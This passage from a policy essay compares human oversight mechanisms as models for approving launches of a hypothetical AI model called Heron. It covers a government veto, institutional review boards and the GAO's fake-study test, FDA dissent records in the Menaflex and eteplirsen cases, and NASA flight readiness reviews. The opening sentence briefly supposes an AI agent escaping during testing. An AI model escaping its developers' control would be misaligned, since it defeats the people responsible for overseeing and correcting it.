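However, the standard mainly concerns what a chatbot says, including whether it undermines "core socialist values", so a model could pass and still be capable of serious cyberattacks. The 2023 measures also don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so they wouldn't have covered an agent that escaped during testing. China's example shows that a government can require prior permission across a large AI industry, and how easily such a system can serve political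 censorship.

### Should a government have a veto?

The best argument for a state veto is that a launch puts people at risk who have no say in it. The chief executive who releases Heron gets much of the benefit if it succeeds, while strangers could bear most of the harm if it helps someone start an epidemic. We don't usually let a company decide alone whether to take such a risk. American regulators, for example, decide whether the riskiest medical devices may go on sale. A regulator also doesn't have to worry that the chief executive will replace it for refusing, as members of OpenAI's SAG and Anthropic's RSO might.

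A veto could also help companies that want to be careful. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because less careful competitors might go ahead. If a regulator held every company to the same standard, Anthropic could wait for better safeguards without losing customers to a rival that launched without them. But a developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction could still go ahead, and people could download its model anywhere.

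Opponents can fairly say that governments know less about the models than the companies do. A regulator who doesn't understand the tests on Heron may approve it because the paperwork looks complete, or refuse it because refusal is safer for the regulator's career. Either mistake could do harm, since refusal may hold up work on new medicines. Approval might also make companies less careful, if they came to see safety as the regulator's responsibility.

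I find the danger of political abuse more troubling. A government that can block Heron for helping to make weapons may be tempted to block it for criticising ministers, and could probably find a safety pretext. The same government might also want to use the model, and so approve it too readily.

A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. Developers could send the regulator their safety report, with any rejected recommendations attached, two weeks before a major launch. The regulator could then delay the launch for up to 30 days if it gave written reasons, and would have to persuade a court to extend the delay. Companies would complain, because 30 days is a long time in this industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to hold models back for longer.

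## Institutional review boards: a refusal that officials cannot overrule

A committee, like a government, can hold a veto over the people who want to go ahead. In American hospitals and universities, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on human beings before it begins. If the board refuses, the head of the hospital cannot approve the study instead.

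Congress created the review board requirement in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service had been following hundreds of African American men since 1932 to record how the disease develops, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men who had syphilis.

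The main rules today are known as the Common Rule. Federal agencies first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It covers research that those agencies support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the drugs and medical devices it regulates, whoever funds the trials. Some private research, such as a company's trial of a new surgical technique, can fall outside both sets of rules.

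### Who sits on the board and how it votes

Suppose a cardiologist at a university hospital wants to test a new heart drug on 60 patients with federal money. Federal regulations, published in the eCFR, require the hospital's institutional review board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with a nonscientific field. At least one must have no connection with the hospital, personally or through close family. If the cardiologist sits on the board, they can answer its questions about the trial but cannot otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, but they cannot vote.

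The board can approve the trial only if it meets every condition on a list. For example, the researchers must keep the risks as low as sound research design allows, and the risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits. But the board is not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. If a study of a virus might help somebody make a weapon, that danger is arguably outside the board's job. An AI company that copied this limit would leave out much of the risk of launching Heron, because many of the people in danger would never have used the model.

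More than half of the board's members must attend the meeting, including a nonscientist, and a study needs the approval of a majority of those present. If six members of a ten-member board attend, the heart drug trial needs four votes. It cannot start if the vote is tied at three to three. It also cannot start if three members vote for it, two vote against and one abstains, even though supporters outnumber opponents. The Common Rule doesn't give the board's chair a casting vote, which the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has.

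Attendance can therefore decide the outcome. If one of the three opponents walks out, only five of the ten members remain, too few to approve anything. On a board of nine, five members would be enough, and the three supporters would win three to two.

Some low-risk studies, and minor changes to approved ones, don't need a board meeting. The chair or an experienced member can review them alone, but can only approve them or ask for changes. Only the full board can refuse a study, so one overcautious reviewer can't block a harmless questionnaire.

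### The one-way rule

Section 46.112 of the regulations makes the board's refusal binding on the hospital. Officials can reject a study that the board has approved, perhaps because of cost or the risk of lawsuits, but they cannot approve a study "if it has not been approved by an IRB". The FDA's version, eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, has nearly identical wording.

An advisory recommendation leaves the decision to someone else. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The table omits the OpenAI board's power to reverse a launch.

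| Reviewers | Executives or officials | Hospital study | OpenAI launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| In favour | Against | Stops | Stops |
| Against | In favour | Stops | Can go ahead |
| Against | Against | Stops | Stops |

The two systems differ only when the reviewers object and the executives want to proceed, which is when an independent review matters most. A hospital director who hopes to win a large grant has a reason to approve a risky study and much less reason to block a safe one. It therefore makes sense to limit the director's power to approve studies but not the power to refuse them.

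The board also decides before anyone is at risk. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the hospital must certify that the board has approved a federally supported study, and the research cannot begin until the certification arrives.

A board that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, in person or in writing. The cardiologist might show that the board had misread a dose, or offer to exclude patients with kidney disease. However, the same board considers the response, and for most studies the Common Rule provides no appeal to anyone higher. A board that won't correct a mistake can therefore keep patients from a useful drug.

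The head of a federal agency can limit the board's power by waiving the Common Rule for a particular study, unless another law forbids it. The hospital's own officials cannot grant this waiver. The procedures that replace the rule must be consistent with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. The agency must ordinarily publish a notice explaining why the waiver is appropriate, which lets the public see what happened.

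A board's refusal is binding, but the Common Rule does not prevent a hospital from replacing a member who votes against too many studies. Four members of a five-person board can also be the hospital's own employees. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may be similarly vulnerable to being replaced after a refusal.

The board keeps its authority after the trial begins. It must review riskier studies at least once a year, and the researchers need its approval to change their plan unless the change is needed to protect someone from immediate danger. If two of the first 20 heart patients had unexpected strokes, the board could suspend or end its approval. It would have to promptly report its decision and reasons to the cardiologist, the hospital and the head of the federal agency.

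### What the minutes must contain

A board's minutes must show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against and abstained. If the board refused a study or required changes, the minutes must give the reasons. They must also summarise the discussion of any disputed issues and how the board resolved them.

The minutes for the heart drug might record a vote of four to two, the concern of two members that the drug could cause dangerous bleeding in patients over 75, and the board's decision to exclude those patients. Five years later, an inspector could check whether the two members had been right and whether excluding those patients had worked, if the hospital had kept the minutes. The Common Rule requires institutions to keep these records for only three years after a study ends.

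This is close to a full dissent record, but the minutes need only give the number of votes on each side, not the voters' names. Anonymity may help a junior doctor vote against a senior colleague's study, but it also makes it harder to ask the dissenters later what they had noticed.

Federal officials can inspect and copy a review board's records, but the Common Rule does not give the public that right. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised nearly as much access.

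### When a board cannot approve research with children

Some research with children has an escalation path that ends with the federal government. A board can ordinarily approve an HHS-funded study if it poses only minimal risk to the children, or if a greater risk comes with the prospect of direct benefit to them. It can also approve a risk slightly above minimal if the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about the children's disorder or condition.

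Suppose researchers want to take spinal fluid from healthy eight-year-olds and compare it with fluid from children who have a rare brain disease. The procedure carries more than minimal risk, and the healthy children don't have the disease and wouldn't benefit from the procedure. The study therefore doesn't fit any of the categories that the board can approve alone.

Under Section 46.407, the board may instead find that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The case then goes to the HHS secretary, who must consult experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law and give the public a chance to comment. The study can proceed if the secretary decides that it fits an ordinary category after all. Otherwise, it can proceed only if the secretary agrees with the board about its value and finds that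 the researchers will conduct it ethically, seek the children's agreement and obtain their parents' permission.

The panel only advises, so the secretary could approve the study against its judgement. The secretary also has some stake in the decision, because HHS is paying for the research. But the secretary must decide after a public discussion, which no AI company's framework requires before a launch. The board also keeps a veto, because the secretary cannot approve the study without the board's initial finding. If the board thinks the spinal fluid study would teach doctors nothing useful, the researchers cannot take it to the secretary instead.

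### One fake device, three real boards

A board with all these powers can still approve a study it should have refused. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in Texas during a trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these serious side effects, but the board had not made sure the participants knew about them. Kutz (2009) described this case to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*, along with an undercover test in which GAO investigators sought approval for a study that no careful board should have accepted.

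The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. They sent the plan to three commercial boards, chosen because the initial paperwork looked relatively light.

The first board asked for simpler language in the consent form, then approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The second board asked to see the results of animal tests that had never taken place, and one of its employees later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board told GAO that the board had voted unanimously to reject the study, and called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

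The first board erred partly because the investigators had falsely told it that the FDA had already cleared the device. Its minutes show that members took this to mean they did not need to assess the risk any further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no clearance. The other two boards asked much better questions, but none of the three challenged the forged licence.

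ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the first board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast responded that it had relied on its members' professional credentials and had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". It agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

Three boards are far too few to show how common such failures are, and boards with light paperwork may be worse than average. But the test shows that boards can reach opposite, unanimous verdicts on the same plan. Unanimity is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a board's members all read the same file and can all believe the same false statement in it. Coast's members had the power to stop the study but voted to let it go ahead, so nobody overruled a refusal.

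The investigators also invented a board, with fictitious officials and a mailbox for an office, and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" HHS registered it. A real company then asked the fake board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. At the time, HHS had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month, and it did not verify the information in them. HHS has since added a warning to its website that registration is not evidence of a board's competence.

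### Commercial boards

Coast was an independent board, meaning it did not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Such boards are usually businesses. In April 2021 they made up only 2% of the roughly 2,300 active boards in the United States, but GAO found that their share of reviews in one large category of drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the increase by disrupting research at universities and hospitals.

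Some policymakers worry that a commercial review board, which earns more by reviewing more studies, will be less careful with each one. A board known for refusing studies could also lose clients to a more lenient one. The Common Rule bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but the company still has a general interest in keeping its clients happy.

Independent boards are faster. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from receiving a study to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18. These four boards aren't a representative sample, and faster review isn't necessarily less careful. Independent boards often meet every week and pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards may also spend time improving a study's design, which is useful but goes beyond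 deciding whether the study is safe and fair.

The argument is harder to settle because nobody knows how well either kind of board protects patients. GAO found that neither HHS nor the FDA had assessed this, partly because there is no validated way to measure it. The agencies also inspect few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office that oversees boards aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that pace, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years.

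Figures on refusals are hard to find. When a board registers with HHS, it reports roughly how many active studies it oversees, but not how many it has refused or sent back for changes. A count of refusals alone would also be misleading. GAO withdrew its fake study after the second board asked a long list of questions, so that board stopped a dangerous plan without formally refusing it. A board that never refuses anything might be approving everything, or it might be demanding changes until bad studies are improved or withdrawn.

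### Asking a second board

Section 46.112 requires approval by "an IRB", not necessarily the first one the researcher asked. After a refusal, a sponsor can look for another board that will approve the study. The Common Rule does not require the sponsor to tell that board about the refusal.

This could greatly weaken the veto. Suppose a dangerous study has a one in five chance of getting past any given board. If the sponsor can try three boards whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. GAO's investigators submitted their plan to three boards without waiting for a refusal, but the effect was similar. Kutz pointed out that a real company could have begun testing the device on people with the first board's approval, whatever the other two decided.

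A company running its own trial has the most freedom to look for a more agreeable board. The cardiologist would find it harder, because a hospital that relies on an outside board must document the arrangement, and its officials could decline to do so. They could also reject the study themselves. But if they wanted the trial to go ahead, they could help the cardiologist find a more agreeable board without ever formally overruling their own.

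Since January 2020, a federally supported study that spans more than one American institution has generally had to use a single review board. This avoids contradictory verdicts from different hospitals, but it also lets one lax board approve a study for every site. The lead institution may propose the board, but the federal agency supporting the research can reject the choice.

A second review is sometimes justified, because the first board may have lacked the right expertise or the researcher may have fixed the problem. Requiring researchers to send any earlier refusal to the next board would be a simple improvement. It would take very little extra work, since the first board already has to write down its reasons. The second board might give those reasons too much weight, but it would at least know which problem to look for.

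### The complaint about delay

Researchers often complain that boards delay studies that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. A psychologist who wants to interview nurses about night shifts could spend 18 weeks of a one-year grant waiting for approval. COGR, an association of more than 230 research universities and affiliated institutions, has asked HHS to reduce the administrative burden of its research rules and make human-subjects rules more consistent across agencies.

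The government is sympathetic, and HHS wrote in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering exempting more low-risk research and making it easier to review trivial changes to a study. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, the blogger Gill (2026) objected that the department was putting researchers' convenience ahead of people vulnerable to pressure. HHS had not published its proposed rule when Gill wrote in September, so it was too early to tell how much protection those people would lose.

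Defenders of the boards can reply that the rules already require less review for harmless research. Many anonymous surveys are exempt, as are brief experiments in which adults solve puzzles or play an online game. A single reviewer can approve many other low-risk studies, and since 2019 most of these have not needed a yearly review under the Common Rule. Researchers are also poor judges of whether their own work is harmless, so HHS guidance advises institutions to have someone else decide whether a study is exempt.

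These are good reasons to keep an outside check, but they don't justify an 18-week wait for a few interviews. HHS could shorten that wait without weakening the board's veto over dangerous research. None of the changes HHS gave as examples would let the hospital approve the heart drug after its board refused.

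## Medical devices: named sign-off and recorded disagreement

The rules for medical devices rely much more on names than those for review boards, whose minutes show how many members voted against a study but need not name them. The maker of an infusion pump must record who released it for sale, and the FDA must keep a file showing where its own staff disagreed about a product and how the agency resolved it. Neither rule gives an objector a veto, and at best they require whoever goes ahead to leave a signed explanation that someone else can check.

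### One failed test on an infusion pump

Many device makers manage quality under the international standard ISO 13485. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) made the standard part of US rules from February 2026. If a company breaks these rules, the FDA can act against anyone responsible as well as against the device, according to eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system*.

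An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A company developing one might require it to stay within 5% of that rate. During development, the company holds design reviews to check whether the pump will meet this and other requirements. Under ISO 13485, the departments concerned and other specialists must take part, and the company must record the participants and the date. The previous US rule also required each review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 has no equally explicit rule, but it requires managers to give people who check quality the independence and authority they need, and it forbids internal auditors to audit their own work. Otherwise, the company largely decides how much independence is enough.

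The company then builds its first 200 pumps, and a technician tests them. One pump, set to deliver 10 millilitres in an hour, delivers 10.8, which is 8% too much. The company cannot release the pump until it has passed the planned checks, and must record who authorises the release. Until then, staff have to label the pump or lock it away so that nobody ships it by accident. They also have to decide whether to investigate. If the cause is a loose part, the other 199 pumps may be fine, but a design flaw could affect them all.

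The company can repair and retest the pump, or keep it away from patients, perhaps by scrapping it. It can also accept the pump as it is, which the standard calls a concession. A concession needs a justification and someone's approval, and it must comply with the law. The company must record who authorised it.

A concession is the closest thing in a factory to an override. One sentence would justify accepting a pump whose only fault was a scratched case. An 8% overdose is much harder to justify, because small errors can matter with some heart drugs. If the company has told doctors that the pump is accurate to within 5%, that claim would still be false after a concession. A production manager who wants to ship the pump must find someone willing to sign the justification, and that person knows an FDA inspector may read it after a patient has been hurt. The company must keep its records for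 at least the device's expected lifetime or two years after release, whichever is longer.

The company also couldn't easily avoid the problem by raising the limit to 10%. That would be a design change, which the company must review and approve before using it, and the FDA might have to agree too. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, sets no such limit for Heron's safeguards.

| Step | Who takes part or decides | What the company must record | Independence |
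|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The departments concerned and other specialists | Participants, date, results and any action needed | No explicit rule that a participant must be uninvolved in the design |
| Release | Someone the company authorises | That person's identity and evidence that the product passed | Largely left to the company |
| Concession | Someone the company authorises | That person's identity and the justification | Largely left to the company |
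| Internal audit | Auditors | The audit and its results | Auditors may not audit their own work |

The main weakness is that ISO 13485 doesn't expressly stop the production manager from authorising the concession, even if the manager is behind schedule. It also doesn't require the company to record the technician's objection. An inspector could read a signed, reasonable justification without learning that the technician who ran the test thought it was wrong.

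### Europe's protected compliance officer

Article 15 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance", with either a relevant degree and a year's experience or four years' experience. A small company can use an outsider who is always available. Whoever holds the role must ensure that the company properly checks its devices before releasing them. They must suffer no disadvantage within the organisation for carrying out their duties properly.

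If this compliance officer insists that the company investigate the pump before releasing the batch, and the chief executive cuts the officer's pay the following month, the officer can cite a specific law against the cut. A similar rule would help Anthropic's RSO.

However, the chief executive could claim that the pay cut had another cause, and the officer might struggle to prove otherwise. Article 15 also doesn't expressly allow the officer to veto a release, and it provides no escalation path if the chief executive ignores the officer. The officer is responsible for making sure that the checks happen, which is a narrower job than deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

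### How an objection moves up the FDA

The pump's maker usually also needs the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Infusion pumps usually take an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its pump is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already legally on the market.

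A lead reviewer studies the application and recommends a decision. The recommendation can then pass through the managers of the reviewer's branch, division and office to the director of the FDA's device centre. Any of these managers can disagree with it, so the recommendation is only advisory.

But the managers are not allowed to leave the disagreement out of the file. Under 21 CFR 10.70, reproduced by FindLaw, the file on every significant FDA decision must contain the recommendations of the employees who handled the matter and reveal "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". Anyone who has worked on the matter may add a signed memorandum, much as NASA officials have signed their dissents before a flight, and nobody may later alter or remove it. A memorandum outside the file has no official effect, and an objection raised only in a meeting may go unrecorded.

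An employee or the company whose product is at stake can also ask a supervisor to review a decision. Under 21 CFR 10.75, the review normally follows the chain of command and must rely on the file. If the company produces new evidence, the case returns to the staff who would normally assess it. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise save its best evidence for a more sympathetic manager. According to the FDA, the commissioner, who heads the agency, can refuse to review a case.

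Since 2012, section 517A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required FDA's device centre to write a summary of its reasons for each significant decision on an application. The summary must cover any major disagreement and how the centre resolved it. The company can request the summary and ask a more senior official to review the decision, under procedures in *Internal Agency Review of Decisions; Requests for Supervisory Review of Certain Decisions* (2019). Because the terms "significant decision" and "substantive summary" were vague, the agency drafted guidance on what they meant, as The Gray Sheet reported in *Draft Guidance Addresses Company Requests For Rationale Of FDA Decisions*.

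Section 517A gives the company a right to the summary, which it is most likely to want after a refusal. If the centre director clears the pump over the reviewers' objections, the company has little reason to ask why. Patients may want to know, but the section gives them no right to it.

Employees who lose an argument about science have a separate procedure, adopted in January 2009. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) describes how it works at the FDA's drug centre. An employee first sends a written objection to the manager one level above whoever made the decision, and can then appeal as far as the centre director. If the danger to public health is serious enough, the director appoints an advisory panel, usually with one member from a list the employee supplies.

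The employee can then appeal to an agency-wide board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist. The board considers whether the centre followed its procedures, gave the employee a proper hearing and considered all the relevant evidence, but it doesn't decide who is right about the science. It makes a recommendation to the commissioner, who decides whether to send the dispute back to the centre director.

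### Menaflex: the explanation that came two days late

Menaflex is a collagen implant for an injured meniscus, the pad of tissue that cushions the knee. Its maker, ReGen Biologics, asked the FDA to clear it as a surgical mesh, which reinforces weak tissue. FDA reviewers thought the implant instead replaced tissue that the surgeon had removed. They also worried that none of the meshes ReGen cited had to withstand forces like those in the knee.

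The FDA refused the implant in 2006 and again in August 2007. A year after surgery, patients who received it in the company's trial had about 73% of their meniscus tissue, counting new growth, compared with an assumed 50% for patients who had ordinary surgery. But the implant patients did no better on measures of pain or function.

In December 2007, New Jersey's two senators and two of its House members wrote to the FDA on behalf of ReGen, a company based there. The commissioner met the company the next month and took an unusually close interest in the case. ReGen applied again in July 2008, this time only for long-standing injuries. The reviewers again recommended refusal, and a second group of FDA scientists independently agreed with them.

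Daniel Schultz, the director of the device centre, then consulted a panel of outside experts. Its members had one week to read the documents instead of the usual three to five. After ReGen complained that the FDA's reviewers were treating it unfairly, Schultz barred the reviewers from speaking at the panel meeting, although nobody had investigated the complaint. They could only pass comments to the FDA's presenter during breaks. The panel generally thought the implant was as safe and effective as its predicates.

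Every member of the review team still recommended refusal. Schultz cleared Menaflex on 18 December 2008, for recent injuries as well as the long-standing ones the application covered. The agency's lawyers had advised him to finish the memorandum explaining his decision by the time he issued the clearance, but he dated it 20 December.

FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal investigation, found that the reviewers had documented their objections in detail. Schultz and the head of the device evaluation office relied almost entirely on the panel's discussion, and neither answered the objections in writing. The file therefore recorded the dissent but not how it was resolved, contrary to 21 CFR 10.70. The investigators accepted that Schultz had the authority to overrule the reviewers, as long as he had legitimate reasons and explained them.

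The missing explanation made it hard to tell what had changed the managers' minds. The head of the evaluation office had opposed clearance in September and supported it in December. She told the investigators that she had felt the commissioner wanted a decision in ReGen's favour, and that she had a duty to back Schultz. Schultz denied that anyone had coerced him. If both managers had answered the reviewers point by point, the investigators could have checked their reasons against the evidence. The lack of an explanation also affected later applications, because another company had already named Menaflex as a predicate and reviewers couldn't tell which evidence had justified clearing it.

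The investigation began only after the Wall Street Journal reported on ReGen's lobbying in March 2009 and members of Congress asked questions. The FDA said it would adopt all the report's recommendations, according to Medical Device Daily. One was to revise the device centre's procedure for staff disagreements, last updated in 1996.

A new team of reviewers concluded that Menaflex was meant to replace tissue and had no suitable predicate. The FDA rescinded the clearance on 30 March 2011, and ReGen filed for bankruptcy nine days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Sebelius*. The FDA had not found Menaflex dangerous, and Schultz's successor had said that the agency had "no basis to question the safety of this device".

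In September 2014 an appeals court ruled against the FDA, finding that the agency should have used its formal process for moving a device into a riskier class (Mullen, 2014, *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority*). American surgeons began using the implant again in November 2015 (Orthopedics This Week, 2015, *Collagen Meniscus Implant Reaches U.S. Patients*). Eighteen months later the FDA cleared a larger version (FDA, 2017). The predicate was the disputed 2008 clearance, which the agency had spent years trying to undo.

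### Eteplirsen: a director judges her own dispute

Eteplirsen is a drug rather than a device, but the same rules on files and scientific disputes apply. Sarepta Therapeutics developed it for some people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle and kills most patients by age 30. Their muscles contain almost none of the protein dystrophin.

Sarepta wanted accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to find out whether patients do better. In the most reliable study, eteplirsen raised dystrophin by about 0.3% of the normal level.

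Ellis Unger, who headed the office that reviewed the drug, thought this was far too little to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, disagreed. She argued that the FDA worried a great deal about approving drugs that don't work and too little about rejecting drugs that do, a mistake that mainly harms patients. This is a powerful argument when patients are dying and have no other treatment. But a useless drug also carries risks, including those of the catheters that some boys need for weekly infusions. Reviewers suspected that the dose was too low and wanted Sarepta to test one at least four times higher than the highest it had studied.

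On 25 April 2016 a committee of outside advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. On 4 May Woodcock told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug. She had not yet seen even drafts of their final reviews. She signed her decision on 14 July, two days before Unger finished his memorandum. Unger told her that, as far as he knew, no centre director had ever overruled a review team on whether a drug worked.

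Unger appealed on 18 July (Unger 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). His superior, the director of the Office of New Drugs, agreed with him that Sarepta had not shown that the drug worked at the dose it studied, according to RAPS's *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval*.

The disputes board reported on 8 August. It found that Unger had been able to make his case and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, so it did not recommend returning the matter to her. But it was troubled by how early and how strongly she had pushed for approval. The board also found a gap in the procedure, which was not designed for disputes with a centre director. A panel at the drug centre would have reported to Woodcock, and both she and Unger thought it pointless to convene one, so his scientific objection never received a formal review. Woodcock was the only person who had reviewed its substance,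 if anyone did, and she "resolved the conflict in her own favor".

The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or have a panel of experts review it. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist and the board's chair, added her own opinion that the evidence was inadequate. But on 16 September Califf chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority", as Lincoln Daily News reported. He said he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, and later argued that career scientists should make such decisions, rather than political appointees like himself.

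That is a good principle when a politician's appointee wants to overrule the scientists. But here the agency's own scientists disagreed among themselves, and by deferring to Woodcock, Califf let the most senior of them win. A panel of outside experts could have examined the question without requiring Califf to rely on his own expertise.

The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September and published memoranda from both sides. They showed that Woodcock had told the disputes board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and had discussed its share price. Califf accepted her assurance that she had based her decision on the science, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. In a memo released later, Unger called the approval "simply a judgment call", as quoted in BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. No AI company has published anything comparable about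 a disputed launch.

### Overruled again

Eteplirsen affected how the FDA treated Sarepta's next Duchenne drug, Vyondys 53. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that some staff saw the review as a chance to correct what they saw as a mistake on eteplirsen. The agency at first refused to approve Vyondys 53, but Sarepta appealed and won.

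Elevidys, the company's gene therapy for the disease, led to another dispute. Public Citizen's *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) criticised two approvals that an FDA director had granted by overruling the agency's scientific staff. One, in June 2024, covered patients aged four and over who could no longer walk. In 2025 two such patients died of liver failure after treatment, and that November the FDA removed this group from the approval. The reviewers had mainly doubted whether the therapy worked, so the deaths don't prove them right, but a deadly risk is much harder to justify when the benefit is in doubt.

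Directors can also overrule their staff to restrict a product. In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine centre, limited new approvals of Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna to older people and those at higher risk. Memos released by the FDA show that reviewers had supported wider use. Written dissents are useful in these cases too, because wrongly restricting a product can also do harm.

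### Whether the record prevented, exposed or explained mistakes

The FDA's records did little to prevent decisions that reviewers opposed. Reviewers were able to keep Menaflex off the market in 2006 and 2007 only because their managers agreed with the outcome. The detailed objections in the files did not stop Schultz and Woodcock once they had made up their minds. Unger's appeal delayed eteplirsen by about two months.

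A record could prevent mistakes that outsiders never see, because a director who would have to explain an override may decide against it. Unger's belief that no director had previously overruled a review team on effectiveness is weak evidence of this deterrence. Directors may have agreed with their reviewers, or reviewers may have learned what their directors wanted.

The records were better at exposing problems. The Menaflex file contained pages of analysis against clearance and very little in response, which gave investigators good reason to doubt the decision. But it took a newspaper and Congress to get anyone to look at the file. With eteplirsen, the FDA published the arguments itself. In his memorandum, Califf also called for a correction or retraction of a 2013 study that had raised families' hopes, according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*.

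The eteplirsen memoranda mostly explained the decision. This is still valuable, because a reader can judge Woodcock's reasons without guessing at her motives. But an explained exception is also easy to cite, and the next company whose drug has a very small effect can argue that the FDA has accepted one before.

Even this unusually full record left out some of the disagreement. Woodcock gave the reviewers a draft of her decision in July 2016, but most of the review team sent no comments. One reviewer, who knew the research she cited very well, told the disputes board that some of her arguments were new to the team and that he could have contributed a lot. He kept quiet because he thought she had already decided. Anyone reading only the comments on the draft would have underestimated how many people objected. To get an honest record of dissent, Heron's developer would have to collect each reviewer's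 written view before the chief executive revealed a preference.

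## NASA: going ahead over a recorded no-go

NASA asks its senior engineers and safety officials to put their positions in writing before a launch, but its administrator can launch despite their objections. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the space shuttle Discovery, and NASA launched it less than three weeks later. They could object openly partly because NASA had changed its habits after losing two shuttles and fourteen astronauts.

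### The flight readiness review

A flight readiness review is a formal meeting at which the people responsible for each part of a spacecraft state whether it is ready to fly. For the shuttle, it was the last in a series of reviews described in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers then reviewed those parts, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired the final review. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

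Officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness, so NASA knows who vouched for what. But each level of review depends on what the level below reports to it.

### Challenger: an objection that stopped halfway

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. From 1982 NASA classed them as "Criticality 1", meaning they had no backup and a failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after engineers found that a seal had failed on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who ran the final review for Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the O-ring problem did not appear anywhere in the several inches of readiness review paperwork.

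On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the O-rings would not seal properly in the cold, and the company advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). During a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and then reversed the advice, although their engineers still opposed the launch.

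The objection could still have gone higher. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, had understood from an earlier call that Thiokol wanted a delay, and he urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the head of the shuttle programme. Reinartz thought the engineers were only raising questions, and later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter up a level. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

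The presidential commission concluded that NASA would very probably not have launched if the people making the decision had known all the facts. The decision-makers never heard from the engineers, so they didn't override them. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and in many hours of testimony no witness mentioned the safety staff. A veto for the head of safety would have done little good that night, because the head of safety would have needed to know about the O-rings to use it.

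### Columbia: safety staff who depended on the programme

In January 2003 a suitcase-sized piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and made a hole in the shuttle's left wing. Hot air entered the hole when Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had struck shuttles before without destroying one, and managers had come to accept the strikes.

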